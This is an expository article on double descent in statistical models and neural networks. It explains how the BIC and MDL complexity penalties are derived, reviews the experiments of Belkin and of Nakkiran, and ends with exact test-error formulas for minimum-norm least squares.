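# Double descent and the complexity penalties BIC and MDL

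## Test error, model size and the penalties BIC and MDL

Double descent is a pattern in which the error of a statistical model or neural network on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model gets larger. Two standard tools for choosing a model's size, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the principle of minimum description length (MDL), seem to rule out the second fall. Both score a model by its misfit to the data plus a penalty that grows with the number of parameters, so a model with far more parameters than training examples should score very badly. Yet such models, including large neural networks, often predict better than smaller ones. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, write that the BIC penalty "seems inconsistent with the double descent phenomenon", but go on to argue that the two are compatible. Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023), in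 *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, attribute the classical criteria's failure to predict the second fall to the large-sample approximations used to derive them.

### The U-shaped curve

Suppose a modeller has n training examples, each an input x with an outcome y, and a model of size d, meaning that it has d adjustable parameters. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that minimize the training error, which is the model's average error on those n examples. The test error is the fitted model's average error on new examples from the same source. The modeller can compute the training error from the data but can only estimate the test error.

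Polson and Sokolov took 20 points from the curve sin(5x) between −1 and 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and fitted polynomials of every degree from 1 to 50. A straight line misses the oscillation, so its error is high on both the training points and new points. Degree 5 is about right. Near degree 20 the polynomial has as many coefficients as there are points, so it can pass through every point, but it swings wildly between them. The model size at which training error first reaches about zero is called the interpolation threshold, and test error peaks there. Larger models are overparameterized, meaning that many parameter settings fit the data exactly. Polson and Sokolov chose the setting with the smallest sum of squared parameters, called the minimum-norm solution. Test error then fell again, and degree 50 predicted better than degree 20.

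Textbooks long stopped at the peak, and they had a good account of everything before it. Suppose that y equals f(x) plus noise of variance σ², and write f̂ for the fitted model. Averaged over all the training sets of size n that might have turned up, the squared error at a new point x is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(\mathbb{E}\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x).$$

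No model can remove the first term. The second is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the fits from all those training sets. It is large when the model is too rigid to follow f. The third is the variance, which is large when the fit changes a lot from one training set to the next. Extra parameters reduce bias and raise variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows, with its lowest point at some moderate size. For ordinary least squares with d well below n, test error grows in proportion to d once the bias has gone. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the regime where parameter counting is appropriate.

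Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives a more intuitive version of the argument. When the sample is small, the set of all polynomials is huge compared with the set of data patterns that might have appeared, so the observed pattern carries little information about which high-degree polynomial is close to the truth. The second-degree polynomials form a much smaller set, and the best of them will have about the same error on future data as on the data already seen.

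The equation above holds at every model size, but it gives a U-shaped test error curve only if variance keeps growing with d. The classical results support that assumption only where d is smaller than n.

### Where the BIC penalty comes from

BIC is an approximation to a quantity from Bayesian statistics. Let p(D | θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the data D, and let π(θ) be a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that the modeller fixes before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability of the data after averaging over the prior:

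$$Z = \int p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Averaging the likelihood over the prior already penalizes large models. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that a model with many parameters spreads its prior thinly over a large space, and its likelihood cannot make up for this unless the model fits the data much better than a small one does.

The integral seldom has a closed form. The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand by a bell curve around its highest point θ̂. One takes the logarithm of the integrand, expands it to second order around θ̂, where the first-order term vanishes, and integrates the resulting bell curve exactly. As Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, sets it out, the result is

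$$\log Z \approx \log p(D\mid\hat\theta) + \log\pi(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\log\det H.$$

Here H is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the negative log of the integrand, evaluated at the peak. It measures how steeply the peak drops away in each direction.

The sample size enters through H. The log-likelihood of independent examples is a sum of n terms, so its second derivatives grow like n, and H is roughly n times a fixed matrix I, the Fisher information of a single example. Multiplying a d-by-d matrix by n multiplies its determinant by n to the power d. Hence

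$$-\tfrac12\log\det H \approx -\tfrac{d}{2}\log n - \tfrac12\log\det I.$$

Now drop every term that stays fixed as n grows. What remains is the maximized log-likelihood minus (d/2) log n. Multiplying by −2 gives the criterion that Schwarz published in 1978:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\log p(D\mid\hat\theta) + d\log n,$$

with lower values better. (Some authors halve this, divide it by n or flip its sign, none of which changes the ranking of models.) The geometry behind the formula is simple. With n examples, the range of values for one parameter that remain plausible has a width of order 1/√n. Each parameter therefore shrinks the share of the prior that explains the data by a factor of about √n, and the logarithm of √n is half of log n.

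In linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance σ² and fewer parameters than examples, minus twice the log-likelihood is the sum of squared training errors divided by σ², plus a constant. A coefficient unrelated to the outcome still fits some noise, which lowers this quantity by 1 on average. BIC adds log n for each coefficient, which is 3.0 at n = 20 and 6.9 at n = 1,000, so a useless coefficient raises BIC on average. A coefficient that captures real structure lowers this quantity by much more than log n, so it lowers BIC. As a model gains useful parameters and then useless ones, BIC therefore falls and then rises, like the U-shaped test error curve in the bias-variance account. This is why people read BIC as a prediction that test error will fall once and then rise once.

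The derivation used three assumptions, and all of them matter for what follows.

BIC assumes that the sample size n is much larger than the number of parameters d. The terms it leaves out do not grow with n, but they grow with d. One of them, (d/2) log 2π, adds 0.92 per parameter, compared with 1.50 at n = 20 for the term BIC keeps, (d/2) log n. Leaving it out is harmless if d stays fixed while n goes to infinity, but hard to defend if d and n grow together.

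There must also be a single best fit, since the approximation puts one bell curve around one peak. The peak must curve downward in every direction, because a flat direction makes the determinant of H zero, or close to zero if the prior adds a little curvature. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, includes these two conditions in the definition of a regular model: different parameters always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information is positive definite everywhere. Neural networks are not regular. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b depends only on the product ab, so the pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3) give the same function, as does every other pair whose product is 6. Once d exceeds n, the likelihood must have flat directions, and Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating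 Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, give this as the reason the Laplace step fails there.

BIC's formula leaves out the prior on the parameters within each model. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) counts this as a practical advantage, because users don't have to specify a prior. But the omission also leaves an error in BIC's approximation to the log evidence, which stays bounded as n grows but does not, in general, shrink to zero. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) accordingly includes an uninformative prior among the assumptions. Polson and Sokolov's argument for reconciling Bayesian model choice with double descent depends on the prior that BIC omits.

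### Description length and the two-part code

MDL gives the same penalty, but is derived from data compression. Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, the same year as Schwarz's paper. The idea is to choose the model that lets a sender transmit the data to a receiver in the fewest bits, since any regularity in the data can be used to shorten their description.

Code lengths are related to probabilities because only a few messages can have short code words, just as only a few outcomes can have high probabilities. There are only two binary strings of length 1 and four of length 2. Similarly, at most two outcomes can have a probability of one half or more, and at most four can have a quarter or more. The Kraft inequality, a basic result of information theory, makes this relationship exact. For any probability distribution P, there is a code that uses −log₂ P(z) bits for the message z, up to rounding,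 so a message with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. Conversely, any usable code corresponds to some distribution in this way.

Grünwald illustrates this with binary sequences 10,000 digits long. If the digits come from a fair coin, any code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits. If about a fifth of the digits are ones, a code matched to a coin with that bias needs about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,220 bits in all.

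The receiver, however, has to know the bias in order to decode. The oldest form of MDL, the two-part code, therefore sends a hypothesis H first and then the data in the code that matches H, and picks the hypothesis with the smallest total

$$L(H) + L(D\mid H), \qquad L(D\mid H) = -\log_2 P(D\mid H).$$

The first part is the length of the code for the parameters, which depends on how many digits of each parameter the sender transmits. The second part is minus the log-likelihood, which measures how poorly the model fits the data.

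For the biased coin, the best-fitting value is the observed frequency of ones, which can take 10,001 values, so naming it exactly takes 13.3 bits. Most of that precision is wasted, because a frequency from 10,000 tosses is uncertain by about 0.004. Naming a value on a grid of 100 values spaced 0.01 (1/√n) apart takes only 6.6 bits, and rounding to the nearest grid point lengthens the second part by about one bit at worst.

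The same trade-off holds for any smooth parameter. Suppose that rounding moves the parameter by δ from its best value. Near its peak the log-likelihood is a parabola with curvature nI, where I is now a single number, so the data part grows by ½nIδ² (in natural-log units). A grid with spacing of order δ costs log(1/δ) plus a constant to index. The sum

$$\tfrac12 nI\delta^2 + \log\frac1\delta$$

is smallest at δ = 1/√(nI). There the first term is ½ whatever the sample size, and the second is ½ log n plus a constant. A finer grid costs more to index than it saves on the data, and a coarser one does the reverse. With d parameters the description length is

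$$-\log p(D\mid\hat\theta) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log n + \text{terms that do not grow with } n,$$

and twice this is BIC. Dwivedi and colleagues call two-stage MDL, their name for this scheme, equivalent to BIC for that reason.

One can use either penalty without believing that the world is simple. Grünwald considers data from an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly. As the sample grows, MDL selects polynomials of higher and higher degree, and these converge on the curve. On this view, choosing a small model is a good strategy for small samples, whether or not the truth is simple.

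### Normalized maximum likelihood

A weakness of the two-part code is that its first part depends on the code for hypotheses that the sender and receiver agreed on, and a contrived code can give an enormous model a short description. Grünwald shows this with Markov chains, in which the probability of each digit depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. If the code may change with the sample size n, one can reserve its codewords for chains that depend on the previous n − 1 digits and whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. MDL then always selects a chain that reproduces the data perfectly, so it overfits at every sample size.

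Later versions of MDL avoid the choice by giving the whole model one code. The yardstick is regret: the number of bits a code spends on the data beyond what the best-fitting member of the model, picked in hindsight, would have spent. No code can have zero regret on every dataset. It would have to give each dataset its maximized probability p(D | θ̂(D)), and those numbers add up to more than 1. Dividing them by their sum gives a genuine distribution, normalized maximum likelihood (NML):

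$$p_{\mathrm{NML}}(D) = \frac{p(D\mid\hat\theta(D))}{\sum_{D'} p(D'\mid\hat\theta(D'))}.$$

The sum is over all possible datasets of size n, and becomes an integral for continuous data. Its logarithm is the NML complexity of the model. Because NML divides by the same sum for every dataset, its regret is also the same for every dataset. Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no other code has a smaller worst-case regret, provided the sum is finite. For this reason, *Theory as data compression* (2026) presents NML as the refined alternative to the two-part code.

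For two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the sequences 00 and 11 each have maximized probability 1, and 01 and 10 each have ¼, so the sum is 2.5. NML divides by this sum, which gives 00 and 11 probability 0.4 each and 01 and 10 probability 0.1 each. The regret is log₂ 2.5, about 1.3 bits, for every sequence. A richer model would fit more of the four sequences well, so its sum would be larger. The complexity term thus measures how much of the space of possible data a model can fit, without counting its parameters.

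The parameter count returns when n is large. For regular models,

$$\log\sum_{D'} p(D'\mid\hat\theta(D')) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta + o(1),$$

where the last term vanishes as n grows. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, show that the leading term (d/2) log n is common to all the main MDL codes, including the one that uses the Bayesian evidence as its distribution. The second term depends on the form of the model, and in small samples it can matter. Stevens' law and Fechner's law, two formulas for how perceived brightness depends on light intensity, have two parameters each. When Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated samples of four points from Fechner's law, Stevens' law nevertheless fitted better in 67% of them. BIC treats the two as equally complex; NML gives Stevens' law the larger penalty.

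Even within classical MDL, counting parameters only approximates the exact definition of complexity. Grünwald, citing Foster and Stine, warns that the expansion behind this approximation is in general valid only if the number of parameters is much smaller than n. The exact definition also has a problem in linear regression with d above n, where Dwivedi and colleagues note that the NML sum is infinite.

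### What AIC, BIC and MDL aim at

A third criterion, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) of 1973, replaces the factor log n with 2, so that AIC = −2 log p(D | θ̂) + 2d. The 2d term corrects for the fact that training error tends to underestimate test error. In large samples, fitting one more parameter lowers −2 log-likelihood by about 1 on the training data and raises it by about 1 on fresh data, compared with using the ideal parameters.

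AIC, BIC and MDL have similar formulas but different purposes. AIC estimates the fitted model's error on new data, measured by minus the log probability. BIC approximates the log evidence, and if one of the candidate models generated the data, it will select that model once n is large enough. MDL minimizes code length, and Rissanen did not want to assume that a true model exists. Only AIC forecasts test error directly, so a BIC score that keeps rising beyond the interpolation threshold is a mistaken forecast only if someone treats it as a forecast of test error.

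Evidence and code length are not unrelated to prediction, though. By the rules of conditional probability, the code length of a dataset splits into a sum over its examples,

$$-\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and each term is the loss on one example after learning from the ones before it. A short code therefore means good predictions added up over the whole sequence, beginning with a guess from no data. Test error concerns only the predictions made after all n examples are in. A large model that predicts badly from its first hundred examples and very well from its first hundred thousand can have a low test error, and its code length will still include every bit it lost at the start.

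## Neural networks whose test error falls twice

BIC's score rises beyond the interpolation threshold, but evidence that test error falls there goes back to 1989. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the pattern to Vallet and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on artificial data by least squares and took the minimum-norm solution. They varied the number of examples n rather than the number of parameters d, so the peak in test error appeared as they added data. Physicists studying learning at the time often plotted error against the ratio n/d. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in particular settings and for very large d, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as this ratio moves away from 1. In 2000 Duin published the first such curves for real data with the number of features on the horizontal axis.

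Skurichina and Duin found in 1998 that adding purely random features can make a classifier more accurate when d equals n, although BIC adds a penalty of log n for each of those features. Duin's experiments also included the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Its error changed monotonically, without a peak. The shape of the error curve therefore depends on how one chooses the fit, as well as on n and d.

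### Random features, small networks and forests

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named double descent and argued that it is general. Their cleanest experiment used random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave over the input space with a random direction and frequency, and the modeller fits only the waves' coefficients. This is equivalent to a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer, or to linear regression on d artificial inputs. The experiment used 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, and fitted d coefficients for each class.

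For small d, test error followed the U-shaped curve. It peaked at d = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, which one can compute directly. Belkin and colleagues found the same shape in four other datasets of photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts.

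They also recorded the norm of the coefficients, the square root of their sum of squares. It also peaked at d = n and then fell, and they attribute the second descent to this fall. More features allow more exact fits, so the smallest norm among those fits can be lower. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the norm (scaled for the number of features) was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother. On this account, the second descent needs a fitting rule that prefers small norms and data for which a smooth function is a good guess.

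Belkin and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. Each network has to match ten target values per image, so they expected the threshold at 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked there. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, because small networks are hard to train to their best fit and the result depends heavily on the random starting weights. When they instead started every network from random weights, the results varied more, but the double descent was still clearly visible.

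Their third family was random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A single tree with n leaves can fit n examples exactly, so they measured model size by the number of leaves up to that point and by the number of trees beyond it. Test error fell, rose and fell again, but this curve is weaker evidence about model size than the other two because the measure of size changes at the threshold.

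Belkin and colleagues give several reasons why so few people had noticed double descent. Classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, and flexible methods nearly always came with regularization, which flattens the peak in test error. In neural networks, the peak occupies a narrow range of network sizes that a coarse search can miss. Practitioners also usually stop training once the estimated test error no longer improves, which hides the peak.

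### Deep networks with wrong labels

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same curve in architectures that practitioners used. Their main image classifier was the 18-layer network ResNet18. They varied its width k, the number of filters in its first layers, which is 64 in the standard network. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks (CNNs), which have 1,558,026 parameters at k = 64. Both kinds of classifier were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The paper also tested transformers that translated German into English or English into French.

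In many runs they added label noise by giving each image, with a probability of 5 to 20%, a random wrong label and keeping that label throughout training. They trained for much longer than usual. They trained the ResNets with the optimizer Adam for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They trained most of the CNNs for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch, and they trained the transformers for 80,000 steps.

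With 15% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the test error of the ResNets fell as width increased, rose to a peak at about the width where training error first came close to zero, and fell again up to k = 64. *Reproducing deep double descent*, written by a newcomer to machine learning, repeated part of this experiment with seven widths. With 10% wrong labels, the final ranking from worst to best was k = 1, 2, 8, 16, 4, 32, 64, so the first minimum on that coarse grid was at k = 4, and test error rose at k = 8 before falling again.

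The table shows where Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in test error, both as the network grows and as a network of fixed size trains for longer.

| Data | Network and optimizer | Wrong labels | Peak in model size | Peak in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | none | yes | no result |
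| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 10%, 15%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN, SGD | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | none | yes | no |

### Effective model complexity

To cover both kinds of peak, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with a quantity that depends on training. Let T be a training procedure: the architecture together with the optimizer, the number of steps and everything else that turns a dataset into a fitted model. Its effective model complexity is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly, on average over datasets of that size:

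$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\varepsilon}(T) = \max\{\,m : \mathbb{E}[\text{training error of } T \text{ on } m \text{ examples}] \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of training examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, and sets ε to 0.1. For random Fourier features, the effective complexity is d, the number of features. In experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, that varied both d and the number of training examples n, test error was highest along the line n = d.

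They hypothesize that any change to the procedure that raises EMC will lower test error if EMC is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than n, but may raise or lower test error if EMC is about equal to n. The peak in test error as networks get wider follows from this hypothesis, because a wider network can fit more examples, so widening it takes EMC from below n to above n.

Longer training also raises EMC, so a large network can cross the threshold during a single run. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of such a network falls, rises as training error nears zero, and then falls again, a pattern they call epoch-wise double descent. The test error of a medium-sized network that can only just fit the data falls and then rises, so the network does best if training stops early. A small network keeps improving throughout. With 10% wrong labels, some large networks ended with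 a lower test error than at their first minimum, but in the replication with 20% wrong labels, the larger networks never got back to their earlier best.

The third peak appears as the number of training examples, n, grows towards a fixed EMC. Adding examples lowers the curve of test error against model size, but it also moves the curve's peak towards larger models, because fitting more data takes a larger model. The second effect can outweigh the first. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers on 4,000 and on 18,000 translation samples, the larger dataset gave higher test loss at some model sizes. For CNNs on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of widths, where four times as much data did not reduce test error.

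These results are awkward for any penalty that depends only on d and n. Mislabeling some training examples moves the peak to larger networks, although it changes neither n nor the number of parameters at a given width. Training a network for longer can also move it past the peak while d and n stay fixed. The BIC penalty, d log n, doesn't change in either case. Nakkiran and colleagues raise the same objection to VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, two other standard measures of flexibility, because neither depends on the true labels or the training procedure.

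### What raises the peak and what removes it

Label noise has the strongest influence on the peak. On CIFAR-10 without noise, the test error of the ResNets only levelled off near the threshold, and the plateau grew into a peak as Nakkiran and colleagues added wrong labels. They regard the noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the task and what the network can easily represent. If a deterministic rule that the network cannot discover scrambled the labels, they argue, a perfect classifier would be as accurate as before, but the network would behave exactly as it does with random errors. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 and translation support this view for model size, because the test error peaked there without added noise.

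The evidence that test error peaks during training without label noise is weaker, as none of the noise-free settings in the table shows such a peak. In *Two Speeds of Learning (2026)*, removing the label noise eliminated epoch-wise double descent, which the paper attributes to a non-standard training recipe.

Early stopping usually removes the peak. This fits the hypothesis, because a network that stops training before it fits its data keeps its EMC below n. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, in which ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise had a peak in test error as model size grew, even when each network stopped at the best time. The experiments showed no case in which more data raised test error under optimal stopping.

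Weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training objective, is the counterpart of ridge regression for neural networks. A stronger penalty makes the data harder to fit. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied its strength from 0 to 0.1 with the network fixed, they found a pattern of test error much like the one for model size. A small amount of decay does not suffice to remove the peak, since CNNs trained with a coefficient of 0.0005 still had one. (In linear regression, a well-chosen ridge penalty does remove it.)

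Data augmentation, here random crops and mirror images of the training pictures, also makes the data harder to fit, which moves the threshold, and the peak with it, to wider networks. The optimizer can also affect whether a peak appears. For CNNs on unaugmented CIFAR-10 images with correct labels, Nakkiran and colleagues report a peak with Adam but not with SGD.

### Why locating the peak does not explain it

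Because EMC is defined by training error, saying that test error peaks where EMC equals n is close to saying that it peaks where the procedure can only just fit its data. This pattern holds across model size, training time and sample size, but it does not explain why predictions should be worst at that point or why they should improve beyond it. One cannot calculate EMC from the architecture and must instead train the procedure on samples of different sizes to see which it can fit.

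The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ε, no formal definition of "sufficiently" smaller or larger, and no full understanding of what sets the width of the critical interval. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) call such accounts intuitive but "descriptive".

Some later results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest, with seven layers, learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 and fell from there to epoch 100,000. The networks with five and three layers showed no second descent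 in a million epochs, although by the end they fitted both the correct and the wrong labels as well as the largest network did. Even the smallest had about 3.7 million parameters for 50,000 images. Fitting all the training labels is thus not enough for a second descent, and these results are consistent with the hypothesis only if the EMC of the smaller networks was not "sufficiently" above n.

Test error may fall more than twice. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data (2026)* reviews work in which test error rises again far beyond the threshold, with another peak where the number of parameters grows like the square of n. The hypothesis, read strictly, allows test error only to fall in that region.

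Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call an intuition. At the threshold, effectively only one setting of the network fits the training data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels destroys its global structure. A larger network has many settings that fit the data, some of which predict well despite fitting the wrong labels, and SGD tends to find one of these. A blog version of the paper, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), adds that SGD does so "for reasons we don't yet understand".

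The choice among exact fits matters even for polynomials. The blog post fits a polynomial of degree 1,000 to a few noisy points by gradient descent, and the curve tracks the true function closely. A reader replied that this depended on how the authors had scaled the terms, because their scaling favoured low degrees. With every term scaled to the same size, the high-degree polynomial overfitted badly. The authors reran the example and agreed that it overfitted, though more mildly than at degree 20. The curve was fairly smooth, with narrow spikes at the data points.

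The intuition about the threshold implies that the fit there is unstable, so averaging several fits should help most near the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by taking a vote among groups of five ResNets on each image, and voting helped most near the peak. But each of the five networks had its own random draw of wrong labels, so the vote cancelled label errors as well as instability.

Cheng and Spiegel ran a more direct test on CNNs. They compared networks trained by SGD with an approximate Bayesian average. To compute the average, they added random noise to the training steps so that the weights kept moving among plausible settings, then averaged the predictions from eight such runs. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the individual SGD networks had the usual peak in test loss, but the average had no pronounced peak. They then made every label random, so that the best possible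 prediction was a probability of one tenth for each class, which gives a loss of log 10, or 2.303. At width 14, near the threshold, the SGD networks had a mean loss of 8.659 and the Bayesian average had 2.303.

This suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fit. But the Bayesian average differs from SGD in its prior as well as in the averaging, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Results from averaging ordinary SGD networks were mixed. With 20% wrong labels, averaging 32 networks was enough to remove the rise in classification error between widths 8 and 10. With random labels, the loss still rose between widths 10 and 14 when Cheng and Spiegel averaged 16 networks.

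Mathematicians have rigorously derived the peak in test error for linear regression, random features and related models. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics (2026)* describes the situation for nonlinear deep networks as more complex.

### Does it matter for networks as people now train them?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent has little practical relevance. Practitioners regularize their networks, for example by early stopping, and with appropriate regularization the peak in test error is no longer expected. The peak is generally absent from the large studies of how the error of language models and vision transformers changes with scale. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025)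 similarly argues that double descent matters little for very large models trained on large datasets, because the gap between training and test error is stable once models are big enough.

The size of modern datasets may be a further reason. Belkin and colleagues estimated that ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters to fit exactly, more than many ImageNet networks had. Those networks would then be on the first descent, where the classical account applies. The estimate is rough, and a parameter count is not enough to tell which side of the threshold a deep network is on. Lafon and Thomas (2024), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, cite AlexNet, an ImageNet network with 60 million parameters, as an example of a model large enough to reach almost zero training error.

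The scaling studies show no peak, which suggests that few large models are trained under the conditions that produce one. This is not evidence against the double descent experiments, because a model that never fits its training data has not reached the threshold where the peak occurs.

Diffusion models, which generate images after learning to remove noise from training pictures, are a recent exception. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters on n photographs of faces, with n ranging from 512 to 8,192. They paired each photograph with m fixed patterns of noise. In simple models, test loss starts to rise when the number of parameters is proportional to n and peaks when it is proportional to nm. After the peak, the loss falls only to a plateau above its first minimum, because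 a network that fits these data ever more closely learns to reproduce the training pictures.

In ordinary training m is around 2,000, so the peak occurs at enormous sizes and practical models lie on the rising part of the curve. The classical warning against large models therefore holds for the sizes people use, unless they regularize. With early stopping, the peak and the plateau disappeared, and large networks did better than unregularized networks of any size.

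The case for studying double descent is mostly theoretical, and Jeffares and van der Schaar accept it. They object to narrow explanations of the curve for its own sake, but value it as a test for broad theories of learning. Nakkiran and colleagues had given examples of claims that can't be proved in general because of double descent, such as that a slightly wider network will do at least as well as one that learns a task, or that one more training example never hurts.

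Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that double descent does not require a new theory. He reproduces it with both a ResNet and a linear model on random features, so it is not unique to deep networks. To avoid overfitting, he proposes using a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. An example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, so that the higher terms are used only when they are needed to fit the data. In his experiments, a 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty matched or outperformed both a second-degree polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-degree one at every sample size he tried. Wilson argues that existing theory already covers such models, provided that it measures the complexity of the solution found rather than simply penalizing the size of the space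 searched.

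## Least squares with more features than examples

Linear regression is the simplest model whose test error can fall twice, and with independent Gaussian features one can calculate the whole error curve. The calculation explains why the error peaks and then falls again. It also shows how much the result depends on which features the modeller adds, and not only on the number of features d and the number of examples n.

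### The minimum-norm solution and ridge regression

Put the n training inputs in the rows of a matrix X with d columns, one for each feature, and the outcomes in a vector y. Least squares looks for the coefficients b that minimize ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared training errors. With fewer features than examples there is normally one answer. With more features than examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squares:

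$$\hat\beta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

If the only training example has outcome 2 and every feature equal to 1, any coefficients that add up to 2 fit it exactly. With two features, (2, 0) and (5, −3) both work, but the minimum-norm solution is (1, 1). With d features, the minimum-norm solution sets every coefficient to 2/d. The squared coefficients then add up to 4/d, so adding features allows the same fit with smaller coefficients.

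Gradient descent reaches this solution without any explicit penalty if the coefficients start at zero. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Every step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients, and this solution is the only exact fit that is such a sum.

Ridge regression minimizes a penalized criterion instead,

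$$\|y-Xb\|^2 + \lambda\|b\|^2,$$

where the modeller chooses λ > 0. It no longer fits the data exactly. As λ shrinks to zero, its answer converges to the minimum-norm solution, which is why statisticians also call that solution "ridgeless".

### The exact test error

Suppose the outcome is a sum of features x_j times their true coefficients β_j, plus noise of variance σ². The features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the regression includes d of them. Let S be the sum of the squared true coefficients of the included features, and let T be the same sum for the omitted features, plus σ². Because the features are independent, the omitted ones act exactly like extra noise, so the regression has signal variance S and noise variance T.

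Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved that the expected test error is

$$
\begin{cases}
T\left(1+\dfrac{d}{n-d-1}\right) & \text{if } d\le n-2,\\[2mm]
\infty & \text{if } n-1\le d\le n+1,\\[1mm]
S\left(1-\dfrac{n}{d}\right)+T\left(1+\dfrac{n}{d-n-1}\right) & \text{if } d\ge n+2.
\end{cases}
$$

Breiman and Freedman derived the result for d up to n in 1983. The derivation for larger d is short. Because the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the test error equals T plus the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients of the included features. The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it lies in an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional coefficient space. Because the inputs are Gaussian, this subspace is randomly oriented and captures, on average, n/d of the true coefficients' squared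 length. The fit misses the rest, which adds S(1 − n/d) to the test error.

Inside the subspace, the fit also reproduces the noise in the training outcomes, which adds T times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The entry for example i is the reciprocal of the squared length of the part of its input perpendicular to the other n − 1 inputs. That part lies in a space of d − n + 1 dimensions, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, whose reciprocal averages 1/(d − n − 1). The n entries therefore sum to n/(d − n − 1) on average. The missed signal and the fitted noise are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. Below the threshold, swapping the roles of examples and features gives d/(n − d − 1).

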